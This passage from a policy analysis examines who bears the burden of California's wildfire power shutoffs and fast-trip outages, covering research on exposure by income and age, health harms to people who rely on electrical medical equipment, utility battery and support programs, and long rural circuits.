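*Population exposure to pre-emptive de-energization aimed at averting wildfires in Northern California* (Abatzoglou, Smith and colleagues, 2020) estimates that PG&E's customers and their families went without power for 12 million person-days in 2019 (a person-day is one person without power for one day). When the researchers applied PG&E's published criteria for wind, humidity and dry vegetation to 2019 weather data, they got just over 8 million. Part of the gap may come from slow restoration and from the researchers' guess about what PG&E meant by "dry". But the extra shutoffs reached densely populated parts of the Bay Area, so a stricter reading of the criteria would probably have left a smaller and less suburban group without power.

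When Abatzoglou and colleagues lowered the wind threshold by about two miles per hour, the estimated number of person-days of shutoffs in an average year more than tripled. The social profile of the people who lose power therefore depends partly on where a utility sets its threshold, and it can change from one year to the next even if no one moves.

Abatzoglou and colleagues also wrote that disadvantaged communities suffered disproportionately in 2019, but they did not measure this. Their claim is about vulnerability to shutoffs rather than exposure to them, so it could be true even if fewer disadvantaged people lost power.

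More recent shutoffs show the same statewide pattern. *De-energization as maladaptation* (Burrows, McConnell and colleagues, 2025) covers all three big utilities from October 2021 to September 2024. The companies carried out 23 shutoffs and cut off 172,566 customers, counting repeats. The shutoffs affected 736 of the state's 25,586 block groups, about 3 percent. A third of those lost power more than once, and one lost it eight times.

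The team scored each block group from 0 to 1 on a social vulnerability index, which averages rankings for income, household makeup and disability, minority status and language, and housing and transport. Block groups with no shutoff averaged 0.51, those with one in cooler weather averaged 0.41, and the few with one on a hot day averaged 0.36.

On hot days, though, two groups stood out. Burrows and colleagues counted a day as hot if it reached 32°C (about 90°F). Only 52 of the 1,199 block-group outages happened on such days, because California's dangerous winds come mostly in autumn. In the 45 block groups concerned, 24 percent of residents were 65 or older, compared with 16 percent in places with no shutoffs. About 10 percent lived in mobile homes, compared with 3 percent. One of these outages came on a day of 43°C. (A table in the paper appears to swap the results for this threshold and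 for a stricter one based on local temperatures. The figures here follow the text.)

The sample of 45 block groups is small, and the team tested many characteristics, so the mobile-home result especially needs replication. It still matters because an area with a low average index score can include the people who most need cooling. The pattern may also be stronger in states where the fire season peaks in summer.

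Burrows and colleagues could not include outages from fast-trip settings because they found no public data on them. These outages came to affect far more customers than shutoffs did during the study period. If they fall on different communities, the total burden of fire prevention could be distributed quite differently from the burden of shutoffs alone.

### Compared with other circuits in the same weather

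Vilgalys chose a much narrower comparison group. The analysis covers 2013 to 2021 and includes a circuit only on days when the area around it was under a Red Flag Warning for dangerous fire weather. It compares each circuit with others run by the same utility in the same year.

Vilgalys gave every circuit two scores from 0 to 100, using CalEnviroScreen data for the census tracts it runs through. The poverty score combines low income, unemployment, heavy rent burdens, limited English and lack of a high school diploma. The health score combines asthma, heart disease and low birth weight. A statistical model then estimated how each score was related to the odds of a shutoff:

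log-odds of a shutoff = baseline for that utility and year + β × score + effects of population and weather

The coefficient β measures the remaining difference between poorer and richer circuits after adjusting for the other terms. The table expresses it as the change in odds for a circuit that scores ten points higher.

| Utility | Ten points poorer, no adjustment | Ten points poorer, adjusted for population and weather | Ten points worse health, adjusted |
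|---|---|---|---|
| PG&E | 13% higher | 17% higher | 14% lower |
| SDG&E | 28% higher | 25% higher | 43% higher |
| Southern California Edison | 5% lower | 22% lower | No clear difference |

A given circuit had roughly a 1-in-200 chance of a shutoff on a warning day, so for PG&E a ten-point difference raises the chance from about 0.5 percent to 0.6 percent. Over several seasons that adds up to a noticeable difference in exposure, but poverty is clearly not the main factor in who loses power.

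Across the three utilities combined, poverty is weakly linked to shutoffs, with about 4 percent higher odds of a shutoff for each ten-point increase in poverty. This average doesn't represent any of the three, because two shut off poorer circuits more often and one shuts them off less often. Vilgalys rightly prefers the separate results.

The estimates are probably less certain than their tiny p-values suggest. The model treats each circuit on each day as a separate observation, although dozens of circuits lose power together in the same storm, and the results tables show no correction for this. The published list of adjustments also omits circuit length. A long rural circuit crosses more dangerous ground than a short urban one, so if circuits serving poorer communities tend to be longer, length could account for some of the gap.

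Exposure to shutoffs depends on duration as well as frequency. Edison shut off its poorer circuits less often, but the circuits where an outage lasted more than 24 hours were poorer on average, with a poverty score of 57.3, compared with 54.2 for circuits with shorter outages. Edison's post-event reports used a fixed outage duration and therefore understated the loss on poorer circuits.

The understatement seems modest. Before adjustment for weather, an Edison circuit ten points poorer lost about 35 percent more customer minutes in each shutoff, mostly because it had more customers. Longer outages account for only about 5 percent, and after the adjustment, the part due to duration drops below 2 percent. Correcting the fixed duration alone would not change many of Edison's decisions.

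### How both findings can be true

An invented region of 1,000 households shows how the comparison can reverse. Eight hundred live in a valley city with no fire risk, and half of them are poor. The other 200 live in the hills, and 50 of them are poor. In one storm, the utility shuts off power to 30 poor households and 60 others, all in the hills.

| Comparison group | Poor households that lost power | Other households that lost power |
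|---|---|---|
| Whole region | 30 of 450 (7%) | 60 of 550 (11%) |
| Hills only | 30 of 50 (60%) | 60 of 150 (40%) |

In California, at least in PG&E's territory, people in fire-prone areas seem to be better off on average than people in valley cities, so a statewide comparison shows that shutoffs mainly reach the better off. But among circuits in dangerous weather, PG&E seems to shut off those serving poorer customers more often.

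Two other differences between the studies help explain their results. Vilgalys counts every shutoff, so a poor hill town that loses power repeatedly carries more weight than it does in the 2019 maps. Edison, the only utility that shuts off poorer circuits less than richer ones, carried out 17 of the 23 shutoffs that Burrows and colleagues studied. Edison's pattern, as well as the statewide comparison group, may partly explain their finding that shutoffs reached less vulnerable places.

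The findings are most consistent for age. Older people were over-represented in PG&E's shutoff zones, both statewide and within Butte County, and by a smaller margin in the later shutoffs of all three utilities. Vilgalys did not examine age.

None of these researchers knew which households lost power, so they assigned each area's average to everyone in it. Those averages can mislead in the mountains, where large homes and trailers share a census tract. PSE's highest total of customer-hours without power was in a Butte County tract that includes the community of Berry Creek. Half the tract's residents have incomes below twice the poverty line, yet the state does not class it as disadvantaged.

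### Unequal hazard or unfair treatment

If the gap Vilgalys found for PG&E and SDG&E is real, whether it is unfair depends on its cause. If it exists only because circuits serving poorer customers run through windier and drier country, the hazard is unequal, but a utility that responds to it is not treating anyone unfairly.

The weather adjustments were meant to rule this out, and the gap remained after them for PG&E and SDG&E, but they are coarse. Vilgalys used daily weather on a grid of four-kilometer squares and averaged it along each circuit, while PG&E makes its decisions using hexagons less than a twentieth the size of those squares. Averaging could easily hide a ridge where the wind gusts hard enough to justify a shutoff.

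The analysis also leaves out half of the utilities' formula, the expected damage from a fire, because Vilgalys could not predict the size of fires well from public weather data. The models explained less than a tenth of the variation. Including expected damage could strengthen the case for shutoffs in poor areas, where weaker fire services would let fires grow larger, or weaken it, because cheaper houses would reduce the estimated damage.

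House prices might explain why Edison shuts off its poorer circuits less, though nobody has tested this. If they do, customers on those circuits keep their power because the utility puts a lower value on what a fire would destroy, and they live with more fire risk as a result. Fewer shutoffs therefore don't prove that a community is treated fairly.

A utility could also treat places unequally if it measures an outage's harm by counting customers or minutes, which favors shutting off small circuits. In PG&E's territory, each shutoff affected fewer customers on circuits serving people in poorer health, so Vilgalys warns that this measure may unintentionally disadvantage sick people. But PG&E shut off these circuits less often, so other factors outweighed any such effect.

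The condition of the lines is the hardest cause to classify. Vilgalys studied fires started by power lines in years when the utilities were not using shutoffs. In PG&E's territory, a circuit ten points poorer had about 10 percent higher odds of starting a fire, even after the adjustment for weather. Vilgalys found no clear link for the other two utilities. Poorly maintained lines would produce the pattern in PG&E's territory, but so would longer circuits or taller trees. The state does not publish the data on line condition that would show which explanation is right.

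Even with that data, adjusting for it could hide inequality. Suppose a utility neglects the lines in a poor district, and the worn equipment then leads to more shutoffs. An analyst who compares only lines in equal condition will find equal treatment and miss the neglect. Vilgalys left vegetation out of the model for this reason, since utilities decide how much to trim. However, natural differences in forest cover may then look like inequality.

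Utilities control much of the hazard in their own lines. According to Southern California Edison's *2026 Public Safety Power Shutoff Action Plan* (2026), each section of line that crews can switch off separately has its own wind threshold. Edison generally raises that threshold only after hardening the entire section, so customers on a section that is nine-tenths finished can still lose power at the old wind speed.

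Edison also reviewed 22 circuits that it had shut off repeatedly in 2025, leaving out the January storms. It compared two years of local wind records with the thresholds that would apply after hardening. The time that winds exceeded the threshold would fall by about half or more on 18 of the 22 circuits, and by about 90 percent or more on 11 of them. Edison will not finish some of the hardening until 2028. The wind speed at which customers on such circuits lose power therefore depends largely on the utility's construction schedule.

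So a difference that remains after adjusting for weather is not proof of discrimination, and adjusting for line condition can't rule discrimination out, even if the difference then disappears. A fair test would need data on each line's condition, when the utility last repaired it, and how its repair record compares with those of similarly risky lines in richer places. The evidence so far supports only the claims that PG&E and SDG&E shut off poorer circuits more often in broadly similar weather, and that at least one plausible cause is under the utilities' control.

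Unlike wildfire shutoffs, the Texas outages of February 2021 had little to do with local hazard. Extreme cold disabled power plants across the state, and the grid operator ordered utilities to shed load, meaning to cut power to some customers. Cutting a megawatt of demand helped the grid about as much in one neighborhood as in another, so the natural comparison group was almost everyone on the grid. Utilities spared circuits that served hospitals and other critical facilities, and had too few circuits left to rotate the outages among the rest as planned. Some homes went without power for days, while others kept it, regardless of the household's needs, because they shared a circuit with a hospital.

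### When the utility redraws the map

California's comparison group also depends on where utilities draw the boundary of the high fire-risk area. Southern California Edison expanded its area in 2025. Its *Power Bulletin* (2025) lists 32 new circuits and 47,000 new customers, plus 123,000 on the borders who might lose power in severe weather. An Edison vice president gave a total of 130,000 added customers, according to LAist (*California's blackout dilemma*, 2025). Edison also lowered some of its wind thresholds and told customers to expect shutoffs to become 20 to 40 percent longer and more frequent (KSBY, *Southern California Edison warns PSPS outages will expand to new areas*).

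The number of Edison customers who lost power rose steeply, from 34,000 in 2023 to 137,000 in 2024 and nearly 526,000 in the first seven months of 2025, according to LAist. Most of the increase came before the new map, so the map does not explain most of it. During the January windstorms, when the Eaton and Palisades fires burned, about 350,000 Edison customers were without power on a single day, according to the California Assembly Utilities and Energy Committee.

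Southern California Edison reported that only 6,853 customers across eight counties lost power in a shutoff that August. Edison attributes the longer trend to extreme weather, better weather models and, as a more recent cause, the changed thresholds.

The changes had a more visible effect on who lost power than on how many people did. *California's blackout dilemma* (Baustin, 2025) reports that Lake Hughes, a rural community in the high desert of Los Angeles County, had its first shutoff in August 2025. The power went off on a Monday, returned for a few hours on Tuesday and then stayed off until Thursday evening. One resident's generator could not run her cooling unit, and some of her neighbors had no generator. People who have never had a shutoff are less likely to have prepared for one, so a community's first shutoff may do more harm than another shutoff in a place that is used to them.

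In August 2026, Southern California Edison changed its shutoff criteria again, announcing a new formula for fire potential and revised wind triggers. It warned that shutoffs could once more reach people who had never had one. In mid-October it was considering shutoffs for up to 245,700 customers, its highest number of the year (Sahay, *Southern California Edison warns of potential wildfire-related power shutoffs*, 2026). By October 16 it had cut power to about 35,000 customers in Los Angeles County and was considering shutoffs for almost 70,000 more there (MyNewsLA, *Thousands Affected by SoCal Ed Power Shut Offs*, 2026).

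All three studies of who loses power cover periods that end before Edison redrew its map of the high fire-risk area. If the customers it added are poorer than those already in the area, Edison's record of shutting off poorer circuits less may no longer hold. Researchers who repeat the comparison within the high fire-risk area will also have to choose which map to use, because the area now includes different customers than it did in 2024.

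## People who depend on electricity for medical reasons

Studies of who loses power measure exposure, and they count every home that loses power equally. Vulnerability, meaning the harm an outage does, can differ greatly even between neighbors on the same circuit. A 30-hour shutoff may spoil the food in one neighbor's freezer and endanger the life of another who uses a ventilator while sleeping.

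People without medical equipment also differ in what they stand to lose. Ham and Lee (2022), in *Behavior Analysis of Socially Vulnerable Households Responding to Planned Power Shutoffs*, surveyed 429 people online and classed about a fifth as socially vulnerable. That group worried most about food spoiling, while the others worried most about losing the internet. An online survey is a poor way to reach people who are very ill or have no internet connection, so it may understate the difference.

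### What fails, and how soon

PG&E's *2026 Access and Functional Needs (AFN) Plan for Public Safety Power Shutoff* (2026) includes the definition of electricity dependence that California's three big utilities share. The definition covers breathing equipment, home dialysis, feeding pumps, power wheelchairs, lifts, electric beds and speech devices for people who can't speak. It also covers refrigeration, and heating or cooling for people whose bodies don't regulate temperature well.

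People who use breathing equipment need power most urgently. An oxygen concentrator, which draws oxygen from room air, often has a battery that lasts three or four hours. Backup batteries for home medical devices generally last less than 12 hours, according to *Co-exposure to planned power outages and wildfire PM2.5 and acute healthcare utilization in California* (Wilner, Jones-Ngo and colleagues, 2026). Most California shutoffs last longer than either kind of battery.

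A power wheelchair runs until its battery is drained, but a plug-in lift stops at once, and a person who can't get out of bed without it is stuck there. Insulin usually keeps for weeks at ordinary room temperature, so a hot house threatens it more than a short shutoff does.

A large outage also removes fallbacks that work in a small one, such as charging a device next door or driving to a nearby pharmacy. The neighbors have no power either, and the pharmacy may be shut. *Cripping Disasters* (Kramsky, 2024), a doctoral dissertation on PG&E's programs for disabled customers, describes how the abrupt shutoffs of 2019 left people with uncharged oxygen concentrators and power chairs, and with insulin in unpowered refrigerators.

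### How many live where the power may go off

The best available count of these people is the medical baseline program, whose members get cheaper energy as well as extra shutoff warnings.

PG&E had about 240,000 medical baseline individuals in December 2025, and about 64,000 of them, or 27 percent, lived in its high fire-risk area. To tell whether that is a lot, one needs the share of all residential customers who live there. The plan doesn't give it, but it can be worked out from the figures for access and functional needs, the much broader category:

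- In the high fire-risk area, 302,000 customers have such needs and make up 28 percent of residential customers, so the total is 302,000 ÷ 0.28, or about 1.08 million.
- In the whole territory, 1.72 million customers make up 32 percent, so the total is 1.72 million ÷ 0.32, or about 5.4 million.

The high fire-risk area has about 20 percent of PG&E's residential customers and 27 percent of its medical baseline individuals. The ratio of the second share to the first is 1.33, so medical baseline individuals are over-represented there by about a third. The ratio is nearly the same for the other two companies.

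| | PG&E | Southern California Edison | SDG&E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical baseline individuals | 240,000 | 128,000 | 63,000 |
| In high fire-risk areas | 64,000 (27%) | 46,000 (36%) | 12,000 (19%) |
| Share of residential customers in those areas | 20% | 27% | 14% |
| Ratio for medical baseline | 1.33 | 1.35 | 1.33 |
| Ratio for access and functional needs | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.80 |

The broader group that the law defines as vulnerable is somewhat under-represented in the places subject to shutoffs. It includes low-income and non-English-speaking customers, who live mostly in cities. Only 7 percent of the PG&E customers who prefer a language other than English live in the high fire-risk area. The places subject to shutoffs are therefore less vulnerable than average by the broad legal definition, but more vulnerable by medical need.

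The ratios are rough, partly because the companies rounded their figures. For SDG&E, whose numbers are smallest, rounding alone could put the true ratio anywhere from about 1.2 to 1.5. SDG&E also uses the state's fire-threat map, while the other two companies use their own. The calculation also compares counts of individuals with counts of customer accounts, so a home with two patients may count twice in one figure and once in the other. That would distort the ratio only if such homes were more or less common in fire-prone areas than elsewhere.

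It is unclear whether the ratio reflects illness or enrollment. Fire-prone areas have older residents, which would make medical need more common there. But PG&E also aims its recruiting at people in those areas who are likely to qualify and often lose power, and the extra cheap energy is worth more to someone running an air conditioner in the hot foothills than to someone on the cool coast. Some of the extra third may therefore be due to greater awareness of the program and more reason to join it, rather than more illness.

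Medical baseline customers were also overrepresented in an actual shutoff warning. They made up about 6.3 percent of the 88,000 customers PG&E warned on October 14, 2026, compared with about 5.9 percent of customers in the high fire-risk area and 4.5 percent across the whole territory.

### People missing from the list

Nobody knows how many people qualify for medical baseline but haven't enrolled. In September 2021 the CPUC authorized the utilities to propose a study of the eligible population. PG&E submitted a design and budget three years later and was still waiting for approval in January 2026.

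Many households that rely on medical equipment appear to be missing from PG&E's medical baseline list. PG&E has asked customers by phone, mail and email whether anyone at home relies on such equipment. By the end of 2025, 38,302 customers in the high fire-risk area who were not on the list had said yes. That is about 60 for every 100 people on the list there, and it includes only those who answered. Some of them may use equipment that can safely be off for a day, but the utility can't tell which.

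These customers get extra warnings, but in a large shutoff PG&E's staff visit medical baseline customers first. They then visit people in the Self-Identified Vulnerable program, who declare a serious condition without a practitioner's certificate, and then customers who have only reported a device. The Self-Identified Vulnerable program has only 1,624 customers in the high fire-risk area, perhaps because the status lapses after 90 days unless the customer applies to extend it to a year.

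Shutoff warnings may also fail to reach tenants in many mobile-home parks and some apartment buildings, where the landlord has the only account and residents share its meter. These tenants can join medical baseline in their own names, but only 2,655 had done so across PG&E's territory. Those who have not joined must sign up for alerts at that address or rely on the landlord to pass on the warning. Mobile-home residents were also over-represented among people who lost power in the few shutoffs on very hot days.

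People also drop off the list. In 2025 PG&E added 43,458 medical baseline customers and removed 44,122. More than half of the removals came in May and June, so the list shrank from about 246,600 to 226,800 as the summer fire season began. It didn't pass 240,000 again until December. The monthly counts don't separate people who had died or moved from people who still needed power but had missed a renewal. Those who missed a renewal would have lost the hourly calls and the visit to the door.

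Medicare records provide a count that doesn't depend on a utility's outreach. *Emergency Department Visits During the Fall 2019 Public Safety Power Shutoff Events in California* (Harding, Berman and colleagues, 2026) cites more than 176,000 Medicare beneficiaries in California who relied on electrical medical equipment or essential health services in 2019. Many lived in counties where shutoffs that October lasted more than a day, but county totals don't show how many lost power at home.

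The three utilities' medical baseline lists add up to about 431,000 people, far more than the number of device users in the federal Medicare data. The larger total doesn't show that the lists are complete, because Medicare mainly covers people over 65, while medical baseline is open to all ages and to people who need only extra heating or cooling. Comparing the lists with the federal data name by name, or at least neighborhood by neighborhood, would help find device users whom the utilities don't know about.

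### What shutoffs do to health

Harding and colleagues studied emergency department visits in 56 California counties from mid-September to the end of November 2019. For each county and day, they calculated the percentage of households that lost power, counting an outage that lasted part of a day as a fraction of a day. They then divided the 497 county-days with a shutoff into four equal groups and compared each group with days without a shutoff, adjusting for temperature, rain, wind and day of the week.

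Visits rose clearly only in the group with the most widespread outages, where the equivalent of more than 17 percent of households had no power all day. Visits by people aged 65 or over rose by 15 per 100,000 (95 percent confidence interval 8.6 to 21.4), about a tenth above the usual rate. Visits by young children didn't change. Visits by people of all ages rose by 2.5 per 100,000, too little to distinguish from chance.

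Harding and colleagues also found about two extra visits per 100,000 for each of respiratory, cardiovascular, injury, and mental or behavioral diagnoses. These results are less informative than they look, because a visit counted toward a category if the diagnosis appeared anywhere on the record. A patient with a broken wrist and long-standing high blood pressure would raise both the injury and cardiovascular figures. The team also did not adjust for fires burning at the time, and the Kincade Fire that October sent smoke and evacuees across several of the counties with the largest shutoffs.

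Wilner and colleagues used a stronger design in a study published in October 2026. They used zip codes instead of counties, covered 2013 to 2019, and counted only the main diagnosis. For every emergency visit or unplanned admission by an adult, they checked whether the patient's zip code had a shutoff that day, and compared that with the same weekday in the other weeks of the month. Because this compares each patient with themselves, lasting differences between patients in age, income or health can't explain the result. They also measured wildfire smoke, so they could separate its effect from that of the outage.

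A shutoff counted as severe if it cut off more than 593 customers in a zip code. The table shows the change in the odds of a visit on the day of a severe shutoff, compared with a day with neither a shutoff nor smoke. COPD (chronic obstructive pulmonary disease) is a lung condition that many oxygen users have.

| Reason for visit | Severe shutoff, no smoke | Severe shutoff with moderate smoke |
|---|---|---|
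| Any respiratory illness | 6% higher | 16% higher |
| COPD | 29% higher | 37% higher |
| Heart and circulation | No clear change | No clear change |
| Psychiatric | No clear change | No clear change |

The COPD result is the best evidence that shutoffs harm people through their medical equipment. The effect is largest in the disease where people most often rely on powered oxygen, it appears on the same day, and it is stronger in people over 65. The uncertainty range, 15 to 44 percent, is well above zero. The worsening with smoke also makes sense, since a home without power can't run an air filter. Shutoffs and smoke do occur together. *Beneath the smoke*, an article on the health effects of the Los Angeles fires of January 2025, reports that many of the outages during those fires were shutoffs.

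The absolute numbers are small. Wilner and colleagues identified 965 COPD cases on shutoff days over the seven years. If shutoffs raised the odds by 29 percent, they caused a little over a fifth of those cases, or roughly 200. This serious harm to a small group would barely show up in an average over all customers.

The length of a shutoff made almost no difference in the zip-code study, although a longer outage should run down more batteries. *The association between power outages and cardiovascular and respiratory hospitalizations* (McBrien, Mork and colleagues, 2026) covers outages of all kinds among 23 million older Americans, and it links longer outages to more admissions. Respiratory admissions rose by 2.5 percent on days when at least 1 percent of a county's customers had no power for eight hours or more, and by 6.7 percent when at least 5 percent did. Nearly all shutoffs last longer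 than eight hours, so California may have too few short ones to reveal a difference.

### What a county average can hide

McBrien and colleagues found that the increase in respiratory admissions linked to outages was larger and lasted longer in the counties with the fewest medical device users. They had expected outages to do more harm in counties where more people use these devices.

This does not prove that device users are safe. McBrien and colleagues suggest that some may die before they reach a hospital, which would lower the admission count. Others may own batteries or live in nursing homes with generators. The federal count also includes people who use electric beds and wheelchairs, who face less immediate danger than people on ventilators. The researchers did not know whether any particular device user had lost power.

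A countywide average can hide a large increase in emergency visits among people who use electrical medical equipment, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a county has 100,000 older residents, who make about 146 emergency visits on a normal day. A shutoff affects 20,000 of them, including 600 (3 percent) who use such equipment. If the shutoff makes those 600 people five times as likely to need emergency care, they make about four visits that day instead of one. The county's total rises from 146 to about 149, a 2 percent increase that could easily be mistaken for normal daily variation.

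Surveys of individuals avoid this problem, but there are few of them. In Mariposa County, in the Sierra foothills, researchers surveyed adults with access and functional needs after the Oak Fire of 2022. Those with more medical conditions or more devices reported more delays in care and more harm to their health. Because the survey followed a wildfire, it can't separate the effects of losing power from those of evacuation and smoke.

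The largest gap in the evidence is the number of deaths caused by shutoffs, which neither California study can establish because neither counts people who died at home. The studies also don't subtract the deaths and illness that shutoffs avoided by preventing fires. Both end in 2019, before the utilities had built most of the programs meant to protect medical customers.

### Warnings, and the penalty for missing them

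A warning gives people time to charge a battery or leave. The CPUC found that in three shutoffs in the fall of 2019, PG&E failed to give advance notice to about 50,000 customers, and to about 1,100 medical baseline customers. In September 2021 it penalized the company $106 million for these and other failures, including a website that crashed and understaffed call centers. PG&E had already given customers $86 million in bill credits that counted toward the penalty, so it had $20 million left to pay. Because the penalty covered all the failures together, it doesn't show how heavily the regulator weighed a missed warning to a ventilator user.

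The system is better now, but PG&E defines a successful notification loosely. When it sends someone to the home of a medical baseline customer who hasn't responded, it counts the notification as successful if that person leaves a tag on the door. A tag is little use to a customer who can't get out of bed or has already gone to hospital.

PG&E also surveys customers with access and functional needs about how they fared. In late 2025, 84 percent said they knew what support was available during a shutoff. But only 64 percent of those who answered a question about medical equipment said they had been able to use it throughout. The figure was 61 percent in a survey a few months earlier.

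Most of the answers behind those last figures probably weren't about shutoffs. In the later survey, 478 people said they had received shutoff alerts that year, but PG&E could match only 35 of them to its records. It confirmed that 28 had lost power in a shutoff, yet 349 people answered the equipment question. Most of the 349 must have been thinking of storms, fast-trip outages or earlier years. The result still suggests that about a third of people with medical equipment couldn't keep it running through some recent outage.

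### Batteries, hotel rooms and charging centers

PG&E's main remedy is a free portable battery. Since 2020, its partners have delivered more than 28,000 to medical baseline and self-identified vulnerable customers, including about 1,900 in 2025, and PG&E plans at least 3,000 more in 2026. About 64,000 medical baseline individuals are in the high fire-risk area, and more than 40,000 people join and leave the whole program each year, so a large share of the current list probably has no battery from PG&E. Some don't need one, and others need heating or air conditioning, which a portable battery can't power for long.

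The batteries seem to work for most people who use them. PG&E surveyed 178 recipients in late 2025, and 31 percent had been through a shutoff or another wildfire safety outage since getting a battery. Of those, 84 percent had used the battery, and 85 percent of the users said it had powered their device for the whole outage. That means about 71 percent of the people who had an outage, or roughly 39 out of 55, used the battery and said it lasted. The sample is small, and a two-hour fast-trip outage is a much easier test than a 30-hour shutoff.

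Larger systems last longer, but fewer people have them. A state incentive program has paid for permanent home batteries for about 4,200 medical baseline customers in PG&E's territory, but the part funded by electricity customers closed to new applications at the end of 2025. A separate PG&E program has installed about 3,800 batteries for low-income, medical and other vulnerable customers who often lose power.

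People without a battery can go to a community resource center, a building or tent where PG&E provides power for medical devices. PG&E has agreements for 394 possible sites and opens some of them in each shutoff. The centers are normally closed from 10 p.m. to 8 a.m., and an oxygen concentrator charged at closing time would run out at 1 or 2 a.m.

For people who can't manage at home, PG&E pays partner organizations to arrange hotel rooms and accessible rides. During its 2025 shutoffs, which cut off about 18,000 customers, these organizations provided 51 hotel stays and two rides. If medical baseline customers made up the same share of those cut off as they do of customers in the high fire-risk area generally, about 1,000 of them lost power. Many no doubt stayed with relatives or managed on a battery, so the number of hotel stays doesn't measure unmet need, but it shows how few people this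 kind of help reaches.

Programs that provide this help can also lose their funding. Southern California Edison used to fund a program in which local disability centers assessed people's needs and supplied batteries, rooms and transport. The CPUC's consumer advocates argued that this duplicated 211, a telephone line that connects callers with social services, and the Commission refused to let Edison charge customers for it. Edison left the program at the end of October 2025. California's State Council on Developmental Disabilities objected that 211 only refers people elsewhere, while the disability centers provide the help themselves. PG&E still funds its version but faces a similar spending review.

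Kramsky objects that people who used to depend on the power supply now depend on the utility to distribute batteries. That is a fair description, but a person with a working battery is better off in a shutoff than one without.

### Why help doesn't settle the shutoff decision

Some would argue, with good reason, that utilities don't need to give medical customers extra weight when deciding whether to cut the power, as long as they look after those customers properly. Supplying batteries to 20 homes protects them without exposing everyone else to a fire, and it costs far less than the damage risked by leaving a dangerous line live through a windstorm. The fire could also kill the same medical customers, since someone who needs a lift to get out of bed will have trouble evacuating.

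That is a reason to provide help first, but help may not remove all the harm, and the decision should account for what remains. In the earlier example of a small circuit with 20 device users, the power stayed on if the shutoff did about $46,000 of harm to each of them. If batteries carry 71 percent of them through safely, the expected medical harm falls from about $920,000 to $270,000. Adding the ordinary $90,000 cost of the outage brings the total to $360,000, well below the $1 million expected fire loss, so the power goes off.

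Giving weight to medical harm therefore needn't stop a utility from preventing fires. The weight matters less as help improves, and it would hardly matter if every device user had reliable backup power. But if the batteries have not been delivered on that circuit, the harm is still $920,000 and the answer changes. A utility that leaves out medical harm because it has a battery program would treat a circuit without batteries the same as one where they have been delivered.

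PG&E already holds much of the information it would need to weight circuits by medical risk, such as which medical customers have received a battery and which have not answered a warning. But a weight based only on medical baseline enrollment would protect circuits where people have a doctor who knows about the program, and would miss a tenant on a shared meter whose oxygen machine the utility does not know about.

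## Rural and tribal communities at the end of long lines

How long an outage lasts depends partly on how far a home is from the source of its circuit. People at the far end of a rural line tend to lose power more often and for longer, and they usually have fewer ways to manage without it. A four-hour battery, for example, can run an oxygen concentrator through a three-hour outage but not through a much longer one.

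### Why distance makes outages worse

Many city circuits have a second way in. If a tree brings down a wire, crews can open one switch, close another and feed the street from a neighboring circuit. A mountain valley often has only one line, so a fault anywhere along it cuts off everyone beyond, and crews may have to inspect miles of wire before they switch it back on. For a home at the end of such a line, as a rough model:

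outages per year = faults per mile per year × miles of line

hours per outage = miles of line ÷ miles inspected per hour

A longer line has more faults, and crews take longer to inspect it after each one, so the yearly hours without power rise with the square of the line's length. Suppose a line has one fault a year for every ten miles, and a crew inspects four miles an hour. On average, a home at the end of a 4-mile line loses power for 0.4 hours a year, while a home at the end of a 40-mile line loses it for 40 hours, a hundred times as long. Utilities can reduce these hours with extra switches, more crews and helicopters, while bad roads and darkness add to them.

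Each hour without power also tends to do more harm. A house with its own well has no water once the electric pump stops. Phone coverage, which may already be weak, can disappear when a tower's backup power runs out, leaving residents unable to call an ambulance. The nearest shop or clinic may be an hour's drive away and without power too, because it is on the same line.

### Fast-trip settings

PG&E calls its fast-trip settings Enhanced Powerline Safety Settings. Its staff assess fire risk daily along more than 1,000 circuits and turn the settings on where the risk is elevated. If a branch then touches a wire, a protective device cuts the power within a tenth of a second, according to PG&E.

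With ordinary settings, the device waits slightly longer, which gives the fuse nearest the fault time to blow, and only the homes beyond that fuse lose power. With fast-trip settings, a device farther up the line may act before the fuse does and cut power to everyone below it. On a long rural circuit, a fault caused by a squirrel can therefore cut power to several villages, and a crew may have to search many miles of wire to find the cause.

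Equipment triggers each fast-trip outage automatically, so no one can warn customers beforehand. Hourly calls to medical baseline customers, home visits and hotel bookings all depend on advance notice.

PG&E began using fast-trip settings in 2021 with a pilot on 11,500 miles of line, 45 percent of its distribution lines in high fire-risk areas. In 2022 the settings covered more than a million customers, and PG&E now says they cover 44,000 miles of line and 2 million customers. The pilot figures imply that the high fire-risk areas had only about 25,600 miles of line, so the settings now reach far beyond them, into what PG&E calls buffer areas. Many households that will probably never have a planned shutoff can still have a fast-trip outage.

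Planned shutoffs fell over roughly the same years. PG&E cut off about 2 million customers in 2019, counting repeats, and about 50,000 in 2024, according to Microgrid Knowledge's *In 9 California Outage-Prone Communities, 9 Clean Microgrids Planned Under PG&E Program*, and about 18,000 in 2025. Fast-trip settings probably account for only part of that fall, because the two measures suit different weather. PG&E's shutoff test requires sustained wind, while fast-trip settings also work on dry, calm days, which are much more common.

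The settings do seem to prevent fires. PG&E's *Enhanced Powerline Safety Settings* reports that in 2024, lines with the settings had 65 percent fewer ignitions during elevated fire danger than the 2018–2020 average. The pilot had shown an 80 percent drop, but it covered only 170 circuits, so the difference doesn't prove that the settings have become less effective. Both figures compare one period with an earlier one, and PG&E was also trimming trees and replacing wire in the meantime. That work must account for some of the improvement, but such a large drop is hard to explain without the settings.

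The harm to customers is much less clear. In its announcements, PG&E counts the people the settings "protect", meaning everyone on a covered line, whether or not they lost power. The company uses the word even more loosely for planned shutoffs. Its history describes nine of them as "protecting more than 2 million customers", meaning the customers it cut off.

Researchers can add up the customers and hours affected by planned shutoffs for each year and circuit, but Burrows and colleagues found no such public data for fast-trip outages. PG&E's *Safety and Operational Metrics Report* (2025) tracks unplanned outages, but its main measures are systemwide averages, which cannot show which communities the outages affect.

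Of the battery recipients, 31 percent told PG&E they had been through a wildfire safety outage, but the 2025 shutoffs reached less than 2 percent of customers in the high fire-risk area. Most of the outages they reported were therefore probably fast-trip outages, though some recipients had owned their batteries for several years and could have been reporting earlier shutoffs, and PG&E had reason to favor people who often lose power.

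The state's Office of Energy Infrastructure Safety approved PG&E's plan but listed 15 areas for improvement, including the company's evaluation of how the settings affect safety (*Energy Safety Approves 2025 Wildfire Mitigation Plan Update*, 2024).

### The Hoopa 1101 circuit

Hoopa 1101 is a 142-mile PG&E circuit in the mountains of eastern Humboldt County, in far northern California. It runs from the Hoopa Valley through part of the Yurok Reservation to Orleans and Somes Bar, and serves the Hoopa Valley, Yurok and Karuk tribes and their neighbors.

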